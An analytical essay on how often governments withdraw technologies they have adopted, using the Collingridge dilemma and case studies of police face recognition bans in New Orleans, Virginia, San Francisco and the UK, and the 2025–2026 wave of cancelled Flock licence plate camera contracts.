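# How Often Governments Roll Back Technologies They Have Adopted

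## What counts as a rollback, and why wait-and-see policy depends on it

Governments often put a technology into service before anyone knows its full effects. Police departments buy cameras that read licence plates, welfare offices buy software that flags suspected fraud, and election officials buy voting machines. Officials can deploy now and correct later, accepting that some harms will appear only in use, or they can test first and lose whatever good the technology would have done in the meantime. A government that deploys first relies on being able to stop. A rollback occurs when a government stops using a technology it had put into service, whether by decision or by law.

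Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the choice of whether to wait and see urgent. Under wait-and-see governance, governments allow deployment first and regulate or withdraw the technology later, once harms are known. Many now practise some version of this policy. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, placed most states in "wait-and-see mode", with the EU and China as the main exceptions. In September 2026 the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, still found governments mostly "debating, drafting and waiting". Some of this waiting is drift, but India has made it policy. In the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the Indian government credits its progress to a "deployment-first philosophy" and ranks responsible innovation above "cautionary restraint", other things being equal.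 Its action plan starts with new institutions and voluntary frameworks, then adds a national database of AI incidents, and leaves new laws on emerging risks to the long term.

### The argument for waiting

People who defend waiting begin by pointing out that whoever writes a rule for an immature technology has to guess what it will do, who will use it and what will go wrong. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, a chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious (2026) objects to commitments that rest on "conjecture about capabilities, uses and consequences", and describes a trap in which uncertainty justifies restrictions that prevent the experiments needed to reduce it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, cite the Audio Home Recording Act, an example of a bad guess. The US Congress passed it in 1992 to govern home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete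 almost at once.

Delay also causes losses that are easy to miss, because nobody can point to the application a company never built, or to the patient, pupil or taxpayer it would have helped. Existing industries can organise to defend themselves, as prof serious notes, while the future beneficiaries of an unfinished technology mostly do not know that they would benefit.

Neither point would justify deploying first if mistakes were permanent. The policy also depends on governments being able to undo what turns out badly, and its defenders tend to assert this more than argue for it. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, gave the simplest version of this assurance in remarks quoted in Analytics Insight's *India Adopts Hands-Off AI Governance to Boost Innovation*: "As and when there's an urgent need, the government will act swiftly." The proposal from prof serious is more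 detailed and calls for an observatory with access to data on how people use a technology, reports of incidents and near misses, and a direct route to bodies that can order changes to a system or restrict a use. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) borrows the idea of an option from finance and applies it to a government's power to regulate later.

An option has value only while its holder can still exercise it, so the last premise is an empirical claim about governments. It requires that officials notice the harm and decide to act on it, and that the technology then leaves service, all before the damage is done. General reasoning about knowledge and innovation can support the points about guesswork and lost benefits, but we can test this premise only against what governments have done.

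Both sides of the dispute over wait-and-see policy appeal to irreversibility. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, ranks premature regulation as a worse error than prolonged study because "legal mistakes once made are not easily corrected". The fear is that rules shape technical infrastructure, and that officials may later find it easier to revise a rule than to undo its technical consequences. But this concern also weakens the case for waiting, since infrastructure is presumably hard to undo even when no rule has shaped it. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) compares waiting to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up, and treats inaction as a decision that shapes a society's path. Both sides therefore agree that some things become harder to undo with time, but disagree about whether this happens faster with laws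 or with technologies.

Winter and Bullock fall between the two. They oppose detailed early rules because such rules rest on bad guesses and tend to stay in place. But they also hold that a government cannot improvise the capacity to act, because recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years. A state that starts only once the risks are unmistakable will probably start too late. In their view, a government has to build the ability to correct mistakes in advance, which a policy of simply waiting does not do.

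### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, gave the standard statement of the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, and by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

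Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution, leaded petrol or the remaking of social life around driving. By the time everyone could see the problems, change was very hard.

Collingridge used the term "entrenchment" for the growth of costs, habits, dependent systems and interested parties that make a technology hard to withdraw. Part of the difficulty is technical, because other systems come to rely on the technology and must change with it. There is also political resistance, which the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes to "constituencies that have accreted around the technology with interests in its continuance". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) recovers some less familiar parts of his account. In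 that account, experts whose work depends on a technology tend to be too optimistic about it and too well shielded from criticism, and competition between firms or states narrows their attention to improving what they already do. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", which he illustrated with energy policy. Planners forecast generous growth in demand and build supply to match, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as forecast. The original decision then looks correct, so nobody sees a reason to revisit it.

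Collingridge thought early prediction hopeless, so he responded to the dilemma by trying to make late control easier. Many readers have instead taken the dilemma as an argument for precaution, that is, for blocking a technology until its developers can show that it is safe. Collingridge advised preferring "highly corrigible" decisions, where discovering and correcting a mistake is quick and cheap, and the mistake does little damage in the meantime. According to Genus and Stirling, this means keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, and monitoring a technology for as long as it is in use. Where the cost of a remedy is unknown, it also means choosing the option with low fixed costs, so that abandoning it wastes little. Collingridge's warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence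 on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

On this reading, Collingridge agrees with advocates of wait-and-see governance that early forecasts fail, but he does not assume that correction will be available when someone wants it. He thinks that depends on choices made at the start. For a government buying a system, one such choice is whether to keep a working fallback, an older or alternative method that can do the job once the technology is gone.

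Croy objects that keeping technologies easy to correct costs money, and that deciding sensibly how much to spend requires predicting how likely and how severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge declared impossible. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a programme to monitor air pollution from cars. Croy responds by treating predictability as a matter of degree. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, and most technologies fall somewhere between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Croy would therefore require only that some of the alternatives under development be correctable, rather than every technology.

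The objection is stronger against inventors than against public buyers. A ministry choosing a fraud-detection system cannot foresee every harm, but before signing it can find out how much it would cost to leave the contract early and whether caseworkers could still do the checks by hand.

Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on a blog that opposes government control of technology, treats the dilemma as too gloomy. It argues that societies have adapted to new tools many times and will "muddle through" again. The post is right that history contradicts any strict law of technological momentum, but Collingridge did not propose one. He wrote, in the passage that Croy quotes, that control is difficult and "not rarely impossible", which allows for cases where it succeeds. How often it succeeds is an open question,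 and the claim that societies will muddle through is itself a forecast about how often and how quickly people correct their mistakes.

### Kinds of rollback

Everyday reports use words like "ban", "drop" and "scrap" for quite different events. Five terms keep them apart.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The function itself ends or goes back to an older method | The Netherlands gave up voting machines in 2008 and returned to paper ballots |
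| Supplier change | One product goes and another takes over the same function | A city drops one company's licence plate cameras and signs with a competitor |
| Restriction | The technology stays in use under narrower rules | In 2015 the US Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records but let the agency query records that phone companies held |
| Return | The government adopts the technology, or a close equivalent, again after a rollback | New Orleans banned police face recognition in 2020 and allowed it again in 2022 |
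| Pre-emptive ban | A prohibition comes before the government concerned has used the technology | Boston banned city use of face recognition in 2020, when its police department said it did not use it |

Removal is the more demanding kind of rollback, and it matters most if a technology turns out to be harmful whoever makes it. A change of supplier can produce the same headline while the technology keeps doing the same job without a break. A new contractor may completely fix a problem caused by the old one, such as careless data storage, but it does nothing for residents who objected to having their movements recorded at all.

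Restricting a technology is not a rollback, because its use continues. A restriction can still be the right correction, and defenders of wait-and-see policy may fairly say that they never promised more than adjustment. Counting only removals would therefore understate how often governments correct problems, while including every new rule would overstate how often they can remove a technology. Pre-emptive bans belong in neither count, because a city that prohibits something it has never bought has no contract to break, no trained staff to reassign and no officials who depend on the tool. Such bans are closer to a policy of testing first, and they are weak evidence that governments can deploy a technology first and withdraw it later.

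A case can also change category. A removal that looks final one year becomes a return if a new council or a new threat leads the government to bring the technology back, so a classification is reliable only for the date it was made.

### Famous reversals and the choice of cases

A long list of technologies that governments gave up is easy to assemble, but it would not show how often this happens. Twenty reversals would be half of all adoptions if governments had adopted 40 comparable systems, but only one in 200 if they had adopted 4,000. The list leaves out the systems that governments kept, which hardly anyone reports on because a council renewing a software contract without debate is not news. Working out the rollback rate, the share of adopted systems withdrawn in a given period, requires starting with a count of all adopted systems, including those still in use.

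The bias can run in either direction. Lists of famous reversals leave out systems that end quietly when a pilot finishes or a licence lapses, which makes rollbacks look rarer than they are. Recent cancellations can make them look more common, because a technology dropped last year has had little time to return.

The seven groups of cases that follow are police face recognition, licence plate cameras, automated decision systems in welfare and policing (software that makes or guides official decisions about people), state surveillance programmes, electronic voting machines, chemical weapons and landmines, and the Pentagon's removal of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, in 2026. They were chosen for variety in technology, level of government (from city councils to parties to a treaty), cause (such as a court ruling, a security flaw or a quarrel with a supplier) and outcome. Some withdrawals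 lasted, while others failed or were reversed. Because the cases are not a random sample, they can't be used to estimate how often governments roll back technologies, but they can show that a removal is possible under given conditions, how long it took and what stood in its way.

In all of these cases the government was itself the user, whereas wait-and-see AI governance also covers products that companies sell to everyone. In principle, a government should find it easier to withdraw its own tools, because it does not have to force anyone else to give anything up. But the agency that would lose the tool is often the one that reports on whether it works, and a government programme, unlike a commercial product, does not disappear when its customers leave. If governments had difficulty withdrawing their own tools, that would be a bad sign for later control of private AI, but success would be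 only modest reassurance.

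## Police face recognition: bans, repeals and use despite the rules

Face recognition software turns an image of a face into a set of measurements and looks for similar sets in a stored collection. Police use it in two ways. In a retrospective search, a detective submits a picture of an unidentified suspect, such as a frame from a shop's camera, and the software returns possible matches from a database of mugshots or other photographs. In live recognition, cameras scan the faces of everyone who passes, including thousands of people who are not suspected of anything, and alert officers when a face seems to match one on a watchlist of wanted people.

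American cities and states began to ban police use of face recognition in 2019. Police in New Orleans were already using it, so the city council's ban was a real attempt to roll it back. Within five years, the council had allowed searches again, and officers had gone beyond what the council had permitted.

### New Orleans: the ban and its repeal

From at least 2018 the New Orleans Police Department had a formal arrangement with the Louisiana State Police that gave its detectives access to face recognition. The Lens, a local news site, established this from emails the city released in December 2020. The city had denied using face recognition until the month before. In July 2020, when council member Jason Williams introduced an ordinance to regulate surveillance, a representative of the city's camera centre said the city did not use face recognition for law enforcement. In early November the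 city told the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Louisiana that the police department "does not employ facial recognition software". Days later a police spokesperson admitted to The Lens that officers used it through state and federal agencies. The department said in its defence that it had no software of its own.

Police superintendent Shaun Ferguson told the council that he had not known either. Misick (2020) reported in *City Council Bans Police From Using Facial Recognition Technology* that the department had no policy on the tool and had not tracked its use. The council therefore had to decide without figures on how often the searches had helped or misled detectives.

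The New Orleans City Council passed the ban on 17 December 2020. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020), the ordinance also prohibited predictive policing, devices that imitate phone masts to intercept calls, and software that tracks people by traits such as clothing. City officials could neither own nor "access" a prohibited technology, so they could not use one through the State Police. They could still use evidence from face recognition if nobody in city government had requested it or known about it. The council had by then cut much of the original draft, including a ban on licence plate readers and a system of approvals and regular reports for all the city's surveillance. Ferguson wanted a delay so that his department could write its own policy. One member moved to defer the vote until January, after Williams was due to leave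 the council, but withdrew the motion.

Accounts of the vote differ. Metz's 2022 CNN report, *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure*, gives the result as six members in favour and one absent. The Lens, Misick and a Times-Picayune story republished by Government Technology as *New Orleans to Reform Police Use of Facial Recognition Tech* all give it as 6–1, with Jared Brossett against. The council's own summary, *Regular Meeting* (New Orleans City Council, 2020), confirms that Ordinance 33,021 passed but gives no tally, though a photo caption in it places Brossett with colleagues at the close of the meeting. The local figure of 6–1 is almost certainly right.

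Homicide reports in the city were 67% higher over the two years to spring 2022 than over the previous two, Reuters reported (Dave, 2022). By July, killings had reached numbers last seen in the mid-2000s, after Hurricane Katrina (Insurance Journal, 2022). Ferguson and the mayor, LaToya Cantrell, pressed the council to lift the ban. A coalition of civil liberties groups sent a letter asking it not to, arguing that the technology had no demonstrated effect on crime (Electronic Privacy Information Center [EPIC], 2022).

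On 21 July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let police request face recognition searches when investigating any of 39 listed crimes, most of them violent. The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) gives the vote as 5–2, but it also names two opponents and one absentee on the seven-member council, which leaves four votes in favour. The mayor signed the measure a week later. The ban had been in force for about 19 months.

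Police regained face recognition after the ban, but with more rules than they had before it. Before 2020 detectives had searched without a policy or outside supervision. Under the 2022 rules an officer needs a superior's permission, and a match alone cannot justify an arrest. Two weeks after the July vote the council added a duty to report quarterly on how often officers requested searches and whether arrests followed. An earlier draft had also required a judge to approve each request. The criminal court's judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them, and the council dropped the requirement and invited them to join a working group instead.

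### Project NOLA and live alerts

Those rules were written for police requesting searches one case at a time. Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, instead sent officers real-time alerts when its cameras picked out someone on its list of suspects. It buys and places the cameras around the city, keeps the list itself and monitors the footage from an office on the University of New Orleans campus, according to Bolts, a magazine on local politics and criminal justice. More than 200 of the cameras could recognise faces, according to *Project Dystopia*, an analysis for EPIC (Agaro, 2025).

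The 2022 ordinance did not provide for this. It allowed searches in specific investigations of listed crimes. The Security Industry Association, a trade body that welcomed the repeal, had praised the ordinance in *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) for completely banning face recognition as a surveillance tool. The Washington Post exposed the arrangement in May 2025. By then, police had made at least 34 arrests after Project NOLA alerts and had reported none of them to the council, according to Biometric Update, a trade news site.

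New Orleans police twice used face recognition without the council's knowledge, and both times another organisation owned the system. A council that wants to withdraw such a tool has no contract to cancel or budget line to cut. It can only forbid officers to use the tool and rely on the department to report honestly. Project NOLA's use was even harder to check because it is a private body, and public records laws do not apply to it. The ACLU objected that police were escaping democratic control by using a private organisation to run surveillance "arm's-length".

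The department stopped the alerts, first in the district that covers the French Quarter and a few weeks later across the city. But *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Project NOLA's cameras still helped in the hunt for ten men who escaped from the city jail on 16 May 2025. Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent by then, wanted the city to run its own lawful live system, without Project NOLA and with limits on its use.

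That summer the council considered Ordinance 35,137, which would have allowed the police and authorised third parties to use face recognition on live public camera feeds, provided they submitted reports. It would have made New Orleans the first major US city with a formal programme of this kind. Supporters could argue that the law should match practice, since officers were already getting results from a system the law did not cover. Agaro concluded instead that a department that had sidestepped modest limits should not receive wider powers, and that the council should restore the 2020 ban.

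Members postponed the vote several times, and on 21 August 2025 Oliver Thomas, a sponsor of the ordinance who was then running for mayor, withdrew it. His campaign spokesperson told Axios that the measure needed "further study on impacts" and mentioned a new state law on federal immigration enforcement (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). Opponents had warned that data from the cameras could reach immigration agents. Action Network's campaign page *Stop Ordinance 35,137* predicted that the police would revise the proposal and bring it back.

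The withdrawal left the 2022 ordinance in place, so case-by-case searches remained lawful and live alerts remained outside the law. The department's interest in face recognition predated the withdrawal and continued after it. *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, a public draft of the New Orleans Police Department's policy, would let officers use face recognition to locate people with outstanding arrest warrants, among others. But in September 2026 the city refused to join a $300 million federal grant programme for high-tech policing, according to Ludwig's *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police* (2026).

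### Virginia and San Francisco

Virginia's ban was shorter, lasting exactly a year. From July 2021, local and campus police could not use face recognition unless the state legislature first passed a law allowing it. The legislature passed one the following spring, and it took effect in July 2022. Because the 2021 law allowed for later authorisation, it worked more as a pause while legislators wrote rules than as a judgment on the technology.

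The pause also did not cover state police. Scott Surovell, the state senator who introduced the 2022 law, pointed out to Metz that they had been free to use the software throughout, including on behalf of local forces. The 2022 law lets local police use the software in listed situations and requires them to publish an annual report. The software must have scored at least 98% accuracy across all demographic groups in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Surovell described the software as a "lead generator" and said officers must independently corroborate any match before making an arrest.

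San Francisco passed the first of these bans in May 2019, when its Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, prohibited all city departments from using face recognition and required them to get its approval before acquiring other surveillance technology. The police said they had tested face recognition but stopped in 2017, so the ban did not shut down a working system.

In March 2024 San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which gave the police more freedom over car chases, drones and cameras. It also let them use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before bringing a policy for it to the board. The measure left the ban on face recognition in place but weakened the advance approval system that the same ordinance had created. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked other agencies for at least five face recognition searches since the ban, none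 of which produced a match.

### Solved crimes and wrongful arrests

Police in New Orleans argued for repeal by citing particular victims. At the July 2022 hearing, Sergeant David Barnes described a suspected serial rapist. Detectives had obtained the man's image during the ban but identified him only much later, through DNA, after another abduction and rape. In another investigation, they had a picture of an important witness to a shooting involving an officer but could not identify the witness. Legislators in Virginia heard about an unsolved murder at a cash machine in Falls Church, where photographs of the suspect were almost the only evidence.

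The Security Industry Association, whose members sell security products, collected these examples. They still illustrate a real disadvantage of withdrawing the technology, although nobody can know whether a search would have found the right person in any of them. The association's best example is a search that police did run before Virginia's ban, after an eyewitness accused a man of taking part in a gang assault. Face recognition and further investigation showed that he had been in jail elsewhere at the time.

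Police have also arrested innocent people after false matches, including three Black people whose cases Agaro discusses. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting on a false match without asking about his alibi, and wrongly identified Porcha Woodruff while she was pregnant. Randal Reid, of Georgia, spent nearly a week in jail over crimes in Louisiana, where he had never been. Agaro attributes that error to New Orleans police, but the warrant came from the sheriff's office in neighbouring Jefferson Parish.

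Both sides cite NIST tests on accuracy. The security association cites results in which the best products are 98 to 99% accurate, with "undetectable" differences between demographic groups. Agaro cites results with more false matches for Asian and African American faces, and the highest rates for African American women. Both claims can be true because NIST tests many products and the best are far better than the rest. Neither claim establishes how reliable the technology is in police work, where the image may be a blurred still and a detective may treat a lead as a confirmed identification. The Williams arrest resulted from both a bad match and officers' failure to check it, and a more accurate product would prevent only the bad match.

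Evidence that the searches reduce crime is thin. The rise in killings does not show that the ban did harm, because homicides were already climbing across the United States in 2020, before the New Orleans ban. The quarterly reports required in 2022 provide rare data on the searches police made after the city lifted the ban. Politico examined roughly the first year of these reports in October 2023 and found 15 completed searches. Six returned a match, three of those matches were wrong, and the searches led to one arrest. These results fall far short of the "force multiplying tool" that Cantrell welcomed when the council voted, though the sample is small and a single arrest for rape or murder may well be worth having.

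### How many bans have lasted

Metz counted roughly two dozen bans of various types in American communities and a few states between 2019 and August 2022. Many dated from 2020, when protests over the police killing of George Floyd turned opinion against surveillance. No official register of the bans exists, so any account of what became of them is approximate.

By the end of 2022, at least four of about 24 bans had ended or been weakened. New Orleans and Virginia repealed their bans and replaced them with rules. California's three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras lapsed at the end of 2022, after an attempt to make it permanent failed in the state senate. Vermont, which had the strictest state law, loosened it in 2021 to allow face recognition in investigations of child sex crimes.

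That leaves about 20 bans that may still stand in late 2026, including San Francisco's. This is an upper limit, because small towns can amend ordinances with little press attention and some bans had expiry dates. Even so, the cities that 2022 headlines described as "backing off" were a minority. Several states have also adopted partial bans. Agaro lists Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Utah, Maine and Vermont as having banned indiscriminate live recognition, but police in at least Virginia and Vermont may still run some searches.

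Some of the bans still in force, like Boston's, were pre-emptive and so do not count as rollbacks. The number of pre-emptive bans is even less certain than the number still in force. There is evidence of earlier use or testing in New Orleans, Virginia and San Francisco. For most of the other places, the only evidence is likely to be what the police told the council, which can be unreliable. In New Orleans, the ban would have been recorded as pre-emptive if the council had voted in October 2020 instead of December, because the police denials had not yet been shown to be false.

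New Orleans and Virginia repealed their bans, which had taken away a tool detectives were already using. San Francisco, where police had only run a trial, has kept its ban. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect from Collingridge's account of entrenchment. Officers who have used a tool can give a council examples of cases they could not solve without it, while officers who never had it can only predict that it would help.

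### The United Kingdom after the Bridges ruling

In Britain, South Wales Police began using live face recognition in 2017. Its cameras scanned Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, on a shopping street that December and at a protest the following March. Bridges challenged the force's use of the technology in court, with the support of Liberty, a civil liberties group.

The Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges in August 2020. It found that the force's use of face recognition breached the right to private life because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also not properly assessed the risks to personal data or done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges rejected the argument that the scanning was disproportionate, holding that its benefits could outweigh a brief intrusion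 on each passer-by.

Police could fix every fault the court identified with better paperwork and testing, so the judgment, which critics had hailed as a defeat for the technology, in effect showed forces how to use it lawfully. South Wales Police suspended live use, and the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, issued national guidance in 2022. The National Physical Laboratory then tested the software and found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups at the settings police used. South Wales Police resumed live use in 2023.

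Use has since grown well beyond its level before the ruling. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, reported that in the year to September 2025 its cameras scanned more than three million faces and led to 962 arrests, or about one for every 3,000 faces. It recorded ten false alerts. Eight of these involved Black people, which is not reassuring, though ten alerts are too few to measure bias. The force planned to install permanent live cameras on Oxford Street in December 2026, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) in Crow's Nest, a newsletter that collects reports on surveillance.

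Smaller forces have followed. Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026) reports that a first deployment in Norwich in November 2026 scanned the faces of over 7,000 people and matched none of them. This may only mean that nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras that day. A deployment in Brighton led police to stop four people.

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police face recognition. Forces rely on the national guidance and on their general common law powers, which are limited by human rights, data protection and equality law. The government accepts that this is not enough. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published on 4 November 2026, the Home Office promised new legislation and an independent watchdog, while crediting the technology with helping to catch "thousands of dangerous criminals every year". Civil liberties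 groups called the spread of live cameras an "alarming escalation", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

The promise came nine years after South Wales Police first used the technology, and it concerns safeguards for a system the government intends to keep. Police forces did not wait for the new law. On 5 November, the day after the announcement, Avon and Somerset Police (2026) said its first deployment would be in Bath later that month, with equipment and expertise on loan from South Wales Police.

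## Licence plate cameras: the contract cancellations of 2025 and 2026

Between January 2025 and October 2026, more than 260 American cities, towns and counties stopped using automated licence plate readers or decided to stop. These cameras photograph passing vehicles and turn each plate into text that police can search. Nearly all of these governments were customers of one company, Flock Safety of Atlanta, and most acted in August and September 2026.

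### How Flock's network works

Police have had plate readers since about the turn of the century (Washington Examiner, *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states*, 2026), and Flock joined them into a national network. The ACLU, quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, explains that the cameras log every car that comes into view. Software records the make, model, colour and plate number, along with details such as bumper stickers and scratches, so a detective without a plate number can still search for a car by its appearance.

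Like face recognition, the system can alert officers in real time, such as when a stolen car passes, and lets them search records to see where a vehicle has been. Flock keeps the records for 30 days by default and has about 120,000 cameras installed, according to Breached.Company (2026), a security news site. Any police agency with a Flock contract can search the national database, but customers can limit what they share. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in late 2025 police in Flagstaff, Arizona, left the national and statewide search networks, kept sharing with only two local agencies and cut storage to 14 days.

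The network is more useful to each member when it has more members, which ought to make it harder to leave but can also speed up withdrawals once some members have left. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, announced in October 2026 that the city would not renew its contract, because the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it.

Richmond's decision appears in a database of cancelled contracts kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that is suing over the readers in Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California. The entries list no prices, but they show how the contracts end. Some renew automatically, so Tompkins County, New York, had to vote to cancel before its renewal date. In Texas, Midland gave 60 days' notice and Manvel gave 30. Many places were still in a trial period, sometimes a free one, and could leave with little trouble.

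Starting a contract can be just as easy. Hamid (2025), in *Procurement Power*, an article for the digital rights group EFF, describes suppliers using shared purchasing agreements to avoid competitive bidding and getting contracts onto consent agendas, the lists of routine items that a council approves together without debate. Councils that adopted the cameras this way may not have debated them until residents complained.

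### Why governments cancelled

The first large group of cancellations followed reports that federal immigration agencies could see local data. In August 2025 an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois records through its national search tool. Two Illinois towns, Oak Park and Evanston, ended their contracts within weeks. Recommendations from Berkeley's police oversight board cite the audit and a lawsuit in which California's attorney general accused El Cajon of illegally sharing plate data with federal agencies (City of Berkeley, 2026). *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the ACLU had counted more than 55 localities that had left Flock in a year.

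A town's privacy rules could not resolve concerns about the cameras, because officers elsewhere did not have to follow them. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request revealed 1.6 million searches by outside agencies. *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026) reports that the city manager had staff cover the lenses before the council voted unanimously to cancel the contract.

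Flock lost other customers because of its own conduct. Eugene, Oregon, ordered its 57 cameras shut off in October 2025. Flock later reactivated one, and the police learned of it from a member of the public. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had 16 cameras deactivated and removed the same month, but in late November Flock technicians installed two more under a work order that should have been cancelled. The city called this a material breach and terminated the contract, according to a Young Americans for Liberty campaign page that cites the city's statement.

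News reports have also linked the cancellations to a television advertisement. Amazon's camera company, Ring, promoted a tool for finding lost dogs during the 2026 Super Bowl and then cut its ties with Flock, which had no part in the advertisement. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) names Flagstaff among the cities that followed. But Flagstaff's council had voted to cancel in December 2025, two months before the game. The advertisement may have drawn attention to Flock, but it did not start the cancellations.

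By the summer of 2026, misuse by police officers had become a bigger part of the dispute. In August, the Institute for Justice published a database of over 100 documented cases. In some of them, officers had used the readers for "romantic stalking", Common Dreams reported. In Lufkin, Texas, a police officer faced 100 felony charges over misuse of Flock data, according to the governor's press secretary.

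Most places that cancelled did not report any abuse of their own. In the Institute for Justice's entries, the usual reason is that residents objected, often after reading about misuse elsewhere. Money also played a part. St. Louis County, Minnesota, gave up its cameras after thieves took half of them, and Guadalupe County, Texas, cited cost and vandalism, though its sheriff still supported the technology. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) contrasts Mountain View, California, which cancelled after discovering unauthorised access to its data, with Dunwoody, Georgia, which kept its cameras through the same national controversy.

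Some governments tried tighter rules before cancelling. Flagstaff set new limits on sharing and storage, but the residents who filled its December meeting were not satisfied, and the council cancelled the contract. Barnstable, Massachusetts, voted 7–3 to end its contract after concluding that new safeguards "fell short".

### Texas and Florida

Two Republican-led states restricted licence plate cameras at the end of August 2026. On 28 August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, shortly before the Texas Tribune reported that a state agency had quietly taken $30 million from a tax on car insurance to pay for them. Three days later Florida's transport department barred plate readers from any manufacturer on state highways. Governor Ron DeSantis had said a few days earlier that where people drive is "none of the government's damn business".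 *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) describes both measures.

The Texas and Florida measures are restrictions, and neither forbids a city to run plate readers with its own money on its own streets. They still led to removals, because many local programmes depended on state grants or state land. Plano, Texas, disabled its cameras after Abbott's order, and Hewitt cancelled when its state funding ended. In Florida, Leon County and three of its neighbours dropped their contracts after the state revoked permits for cameras on state roads. Several sheriffs there stopped using the cameras altogether, which the state had not required.

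El Paso's council voted unanimously in September to shut down 150 cameras and to require council approval before officials deploy any in future.

These orders also suggested that opposition to the cameras crossed party lines. Fortune's *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (2026) described the company as already a "bipartisan target". In liberal cities, opponents mostly feared immigration raids, while many officials in conservative counties objected to warrantless tracking in general. In Hood County, Texas, a constable covered the cameras himself after commissioners voted to remove them. "Privacy isn't optional," he wrote in a post quoted in The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026).

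### How many governments left

Secure Justice, an Oakland group that campaigns against surveillance, has the most widely quoted count. By late August 2026 it had recorded 214 cities and counties dropping Flock since 2021, 165 of them in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The group's count for August alone soon passed 90.

Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* draws on a spreadsheet that volunteers help to maintain. It includes suspensions as well as terminations and non-renewals, and it dates each one by the vote, announcement or news report, which may come well before the cameras are switched off. A suspended programme can restart, so the total is higher than the number of rollbacks. The table does not record what a city bought next.

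The Institute for Justice's list suits the question better, because it leaves out pauses and changes of supplier. It had 284 entries by 22 October 2026, all from 2025 or later. Of these, 199 were early terminations, 56 were contracts that governments let expire and 14 were programmes that lost their funding. The other 15 were plans cancelled before the cameras entered service, which are not rollbacks. Two places appear twice. Excluding the duplicates and the cancelled plans leaves 268 governments that had used plate readers and then ended their programmes or set a date to do so.

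The Institute for Justice and Secure Justice both want the cameras gone, so they have reason to look hard for cancellations and little reason to look for places that changed their minds. But their entries link to public decisions that anyone can check, and their figures for August are close, at 86 and just over 90 respectively. The greater risk may be that both lists miss small towns that let a contract lapse without announcing it.

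Flock told TechSpot that more than 5,000 communities use its products. The 268 departures over 22 months therefore imply a rollback rate of about 5%. This rate is only approximate, because a "community" may contain several agencies with separate contracts, and the company's total may include customers who buy other products.

Cancellations also rose suddenly above the average in August and September 2026, which account for 175 of the 284 entries. At that pace, Flock would lose about a fifth of its customers in a year. There are only 30 entries for the first three weeks of October, so the surge may have been fading, though late reports could raise that figure.

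Flock says it is still growing. Its spokesperson, Courtney Terlecki, said in August that new city partnerships had outpaced "nonrenewals" by about ten to one in 2026, but the company did not give the numbers behind this ratio. If it covered all 165 departures that Secure Justice had counted by then, Flock would have signed about 1,650 new cities in eight months, a third of its customer base. The ratio is easier to believe if "nonrenewals" means only contracts that ran out, but that would exclude the early terminations that make up most of the Institute for Justice's list. Even so, Flock could be growing while more cities leave, and the use of plate readers as a whole was probably still spreading when the surge in departures began.

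### Removals and changes of supplier

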